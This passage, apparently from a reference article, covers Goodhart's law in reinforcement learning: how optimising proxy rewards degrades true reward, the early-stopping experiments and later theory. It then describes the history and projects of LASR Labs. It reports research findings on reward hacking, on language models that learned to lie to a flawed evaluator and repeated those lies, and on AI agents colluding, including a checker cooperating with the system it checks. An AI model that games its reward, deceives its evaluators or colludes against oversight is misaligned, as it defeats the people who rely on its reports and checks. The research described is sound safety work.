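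Moving sideways from the proxy's direction lowers a policy's score because the true reward may point the other way. For the robot, measured from the centre of the triangle, always tipping is 0.53 along the proxy's direction and 0.62 sideways. With θ = 30°, it scores 0.53 − 0.58 × 0.62, or about 0.18. The early-stopping policy is 0.42 along and has no sideways component, so it scores 0.42, the best available. The two methods give the same policy here, but in general the second can select from more policies. Any local maximum of its objective is also the global maximum.

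Karwowski and colleagues tested only early stopping. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach and addresses the heavy computation needed to calculate occupancy measures in large environments. Its algorithm trains a classifier to estimate how the agent's occupancy measure differs from that of a reference policy. It then uses the estimate to find the worst-case reward and updates the policy against that reward. The guarantees depend on the estimate's accuracy.

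### Experiments in small environments

To find out how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues used four kinds of environment:

- **Gridworld:** square grids up to 14 cells wide, with end states in two corners.
- **Cliff:** grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent moving next to the edge falls in half the time.
- **RandomMDP:** up to 512 states with random transitions between them.
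- **TreeMDP:** branching trees up to nine levels deep, where half the endpoints lead back to the start.

For each environment, they drew two random reward functions. One served as the true reward, and mixtures of the two served as ten proxies at different distances from it. They then increased the optimisation pressure by making the policy gradually less random. The drop height is the highest true return along the way minus the final one, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. (The preprint defines it with the opposite sign but still counts positive values as drops.)

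A drop occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The paper calls Goodharting "common (albeit not universal)", which fits this result better than the introduction's claim that it occurs "with high probability". Drops were more severe when the proxy was further from the true reward, as expected from the geometry, and when the agent gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no significant difference, so there was no sign that the problem goes away in larger environments.

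Most drops were small. In a separate set of random environments, the fitted average drop rose from about 0.003 for very short-sighted agents to 0.010 for the most far-sighted, though these averages appear to include cases with no drop.

The commenter who doubted the link to language models also called random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". Random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to 90° apart, so Goodharting would look normal. Mixing the rewards partly addresses this by producing proxies at a range of distances. But the 19.3% figure still depends on how the researchers drew and mixed the rewards, and it is weak evidence of how often proxies designed by people would fail. The geometric argument does not depend on random rewards.

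Early stopping prevented every drop, apart from about 1% of runs in which the calculation failed. The researchers knew both rewards in these tests, so they could give the algorithm a correct θ. Even so, stopping early cost a lot of true reward. These are the losses for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results:

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
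| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Ordinary Gridworld | 29% | 21% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% |
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |

In the random environments, the early-stopping rule usually lost almost no true reward, but a minority of large losses raised the average. Among runs with a drop in true reward, the paper's fitted line suggests that stopping early gains reward on average only when the drop would have exceeded about 0.2. Most drops were much smaller, so the rule usually lost more reward than it preserved. "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" recommends the rule only where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

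### Later work on when strong optimisation does harm

In a finite MDP with bounded rewards, even a badly wrong proxy can do only limited damage. Other researchers have studied what happens without such limits, writing the proxy M as the true goal G plus an error ξ and modelling strong optimisation as selecting only outcomes where M is extremely high. The result depends on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how quickly their extreme values become rare.

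*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimising a proxy becomes first useless and then harmful as the tail of the proxy's error grows heavier relative to the goal's. When the error's tail is heavy, a very high proxy score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good outcome.

Much of the earlier theory assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal. For example, if the goal's variance is 4, the error's is 1 and they are independent, outcomes with a proxy score above a very high threshold m have an average goal value of about 0.8m. As m rises, the correlation between goal and proxy among these outcomes shrinks to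 zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart because selecting on the proxy still helps, even though the proxy becomes a poor guide to which of the top outcomes is best.

They also constructed a case in which the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small, so strong selection drives the goal towards its minimum of zero. With one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. Tail weight alone therefore can't predict the harm, which also depends on how the goal and error are related.

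In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examined very capable agents with a fixed proxy objective that depends only on outcomes. They compared an untrained robot, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal, which might rearrange the world disastrously for people. They defined a catastrophe as a result below a threshold set between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. A reward learned from human choices would therefore need an impractically large dataset.

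In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results, much as early stopping can work better than no training or full training. However, the proof assumes that nearly all outcomes are about equally worthless to the designer and that an untrained agent does much better than one pursuing an arbitrary goal. The result also covers only fixed objectives, so it does not directly rule out the approach of Karwowski and colleagues in which the designer keeps improving the proxy during training.

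## AI Safety Hub Labs and LASR Labs

The Oxford student programme behind the Goodhart paper was called OxAI Safety Labs. Griffin later helped run a larger programme of the same kind, which was called AI Safety Hub Labs in 2023 and LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) by April 2024.

### From a student group to a London programme

In January 2022, students at Oxford founded a group for technical AI safety. Within months they were running supervised research projects called "Labs", alongside talks and an introductory course. They reported in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that each project took only about an hour a week of an expert's time, which they thought was particularly valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. They later added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in the post.

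AI Safety Hub very probably links OxAI Safety Labs to the later programme. OxAI Safety Labs used an email address at AI Safety Hub's domain, and the two seem to share an organiser. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, gave Julia Karbing $60,000 to pay Oxford students to try out supervised AI safety research (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, in the fund's payout report, *April 2023*). Karbing later directed AI Safety Hub, which received $203,959 in start-up grants from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. However, LASR Labs traces its history only to AI Safety Hub Labs.

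Open Philanthropy also made two grants for the research programme itself. The first, of £37,359, went to AI Safety Hub to match students with mentors. It came after the funder's support of September 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* page. The second, of £230,010, was made under the new name, LASR Labs. Griffin was still using the old name in November 2023, so the second grant probably dates from 2024 or later. At the £11,000 stipend LASR Labs later paid, the first grant would cover three participants and the second about twenty, with little left for staff or offices.

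Despite its new name, LASR Labs is unrelated to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, also called LASR, which the British government launched in November 2024. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* page describes the government's laboratory as a public-private partnership and lists Oxford University among the organisations that supply its experts. The two names are easy to confuse, and Griffin's links to both Oxford and a government institute make the mistake more likely.

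### How a round works

Griffin posted the call for applications to LASR Labs' spring 2025 round. The programme looked for strong quantitative skills and some experience of machine learning, but had no fixed requirements. Candidates completed a work test and an interview.

Participants spent the first week, "week 0", studying and criticising a handful of possible projects. At the end of the week they stated their preferences, and the staff matched them into teams of three or four. Each team had twelve weeks to write and submit a paper under an experienced supervisor. The staff also arranged reading groups, talks and career coaching, and helped teams keep to their plans. Everyone worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety organisations share.

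LASR Labs runs Week 0 because, in its view, judging which projects are worth doing is a skill that often takes years to develop. A week can only be a start. Participants choose among projects that others have proposed, so they get more practice judging research questions than coming up with them.

The working conditions have changed a lot since 2023:

| | Summer 2023 | Spring 2025 | Winter 2027 |
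|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Hours | Part-time or full-time | Full-time | Full-time |
| Team size | 3–5 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Stipend | None | £11,000 | £15,000 |

AI Safety Hub blamed a lack of funding for the unpaid round. Money was tight across the field, and the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022. By summer 2024 the programme was full-time in London, though still 12 weeks long. The stipend was still £11,000 for the July to October 2026 round, according to *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026). From January 2027 LASR Labs offers £15,000, a rise of 36%, which works out to about £1,150 a week. Few people can work full-time in London for three months without pay, so the stipend affects who can apply.

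### Griffin's part in the programme

The clearest account of Griffin's work comes from a participant in the summer 2024 round, whom LASR Labs quoted in its October call. The participant praised "Erin and Charlie" for finding excellent mentors with well-scoped projects, connecting people with the resources they needed, and introducing key topics in the first week. "Charlie" is almost certainly Griffin, and "Erin" is almost certainly Erin Robertson, who advertised the next round in a mailing-list message, *LASR Labs: Apply by Oct 27th* (Robertson, 2024). LASR Labs chose the quotation to attract applicants, so its praise is less reliable than its description of what the two did.

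Finding mentors and scoping projects matter a great deal in a programme this short. A team that starts with too large a question has little time to change course. Two of the five supervisors in 2023, Joar Skalse and Lewis Hammond, had written the ranked-objectives paper with Griffin. Griffin may have recruited them, but both were well known among AI safety researchers in Oxford.

Griffin co-wrote both of the programme's 2024 calls. The April call also appears on Robertson's profile, and the October call on Joe Hardie's. Griffin's job title and start and end dates are unclear, but the posts show that Griffin was involved from November 2023 to October 2024.

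A grant may have supported Griffin before that. In January 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded a Charlie Griffin $35,000 for eight months of alignment work, which Bergal and colleagues describe as "assisting academics, skilling up and personal research". The recipient is probably the same person, because the subject fits and the eight months would have ended shortly before the studentship began.

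Griffin is also listed as a co-author of *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024), a LessWrong post about an event where participants wrote down how they expected AI to develop, in five stages between the present and artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In groups of three, they then discussed questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if someone's scenario came true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally preferred the writing to the discussion. Griffin was presumably one of the organisers, but their role is unclear. Another co-author, Eli, wrote the personal reflections in the post.

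### The five projects of 2023

The 2023 round had 22 participants in five teams, and Griffin summarised their work on behalf of AI Safety Hub. Three of the projects continued the line of research in his own papers, on rewards and what agents learn from them.

Skalse's team examined what a reward function can express. Most methods for learning rewards from people assume that the goal fits a Markov reward, which depends only on what is happening now. Some goals don't fit. If a robot is told to enter a room exactly once, for example, its reward depends on whether it has already been there, which the state may not record. The team compared 17 ways of stating a goal, including long-run averages, temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events) and three kinds of multi-objective learning. They ranked them by which could express every task that another could. The ranking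 covers only exact expression, so a low-ranked method might still come close enough for practical use. Some of the methods would also need changes before anyone could train an agent with them, and those changes could alter the ranking.

Francis Rhys Ward's team studied deception in language models. They trained models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to lie. This is another example of a flawed proxy reward, since a false answer that the evaluator accepts earns as much reward as a true one. To separate lies from honest errors, the team tested whether the models accepted the false statements as true, and found that they sometimes did not. Larger models learned to lie from fewer evaluator errors in the training data, and confined their lies more closely to the cases that the evaluator got wrong. They also repeated their lies when questioned,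 without being trained to. The study covers only deception that arises from faulty rewards. The team also assumed that the models lack self-awareness, so the tests may not work on a model that knows it is being evaluated.

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team studied which features of a text a language model learns to rely on when it is trained further with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model is rewarded for recognising polite messages, and nearly all the polite messages in its training data contain the word "please". The model could learn to recognise politeness or just look for the word. The team found that models tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to extract from what they had already learned. When the intended feature is hard to extract, the model needs more training examples to stop relying on the shortcut. The largest model tested, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters and was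 already small in 2023, so the results may not apply to today's models.

The other two projects were further from Griffin's research. Nandi Schoots's team studied Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), a method for detecting whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, regardless of what the model says. CCS trains a simple probe on the model's internal activations for pairs of opposite statements, so that the probabilities the probe gives to the two statements add up to 1. The team found a different training objective that produces similar probes. It favors a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart, while the midpoints of all the pairs lie close together. For example, if one pair sits at −2 and 2 along some direction and another at 3 and −3, the gaps are 4 and 6 and both midpoints are 0, so that direction scores well.

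The result helps to explain what CCS detects, but the new objective is not yet a replacement for it. Its main appeal would be that, like CCS, it doesn't need statements labelled as true or false, but the team still used labelled data to choose one of its settings. In separate experiments, they found attacks that made language models answer questions badly, while CCS became less accurate but still worked fairly well.

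Hammond's team studied collusion, in which AI agents learn to benefit jointly at the expense of others. For instance, two pricing programs might learn not to undercut each other, leaving customers to pay more. The team formally defined collusion and proposed three ways to change the rules of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. They proved that the changes reduce collusion, and experiments with Q-learning agents supported this. Collusion also matters for AI safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because the checker could learn to cooperate with the system it is meant to check. The team left more complex games, and the cost of changing their rules, to later work.

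### Publications and careers

In November 2023, AI Safety Hub reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted three papers, on collusion, CCS and reinforcement learning in language models. These workshops are smaller events attached to the main conference and often take preliminary work. The papers on deception and on ways of stating goals were still under review. By October 2024, LASR Labs reported that four of the five papers had been accepted, and it mentioned ICLR, a main conference, as well as the NeurIPS workshops. The two counts are consistent if ICLR accepted one of the two remaining papers between the two reports. The Goodhart paper also appeared at ICLR but was not one of the five.

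According to LASR Labs, later rounds did even better, with NeurIPS workshops accepting all five papers from summer 2024. In its latest call, it also reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of them chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another leading conference. These results are good for teams with only twelve weeks, though some of the credit belongs to supervisors who brought promising questions.

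LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at organisations including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. By April 2024, three people from the 2023 round were working at the institute. Participants in summer 2024 gave the programme an average of 9.25 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it.

These figures don't show what participants would have done without the programme. LASR Labs selects people with strong technical skills who want to join a safety team within a year, so many would probably have entered the field anyway. Felix Hofstätter, for example, took part in the 2023 deception project and later supervised for LASR Labs while at Apollo. The programme may have helped him, but he had already entered the field. Bergal and colleagues list a November 2022 grant to him of $25,383 for six months of alignment research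 on how AI might manipulate people.

If 70% of equally qualified applicants found such work without attending, the programme would account for only about 20 of the 90 percentage points. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out would give a better estimate, but with around 20 places per round, collecting enough cases would take several rounds.
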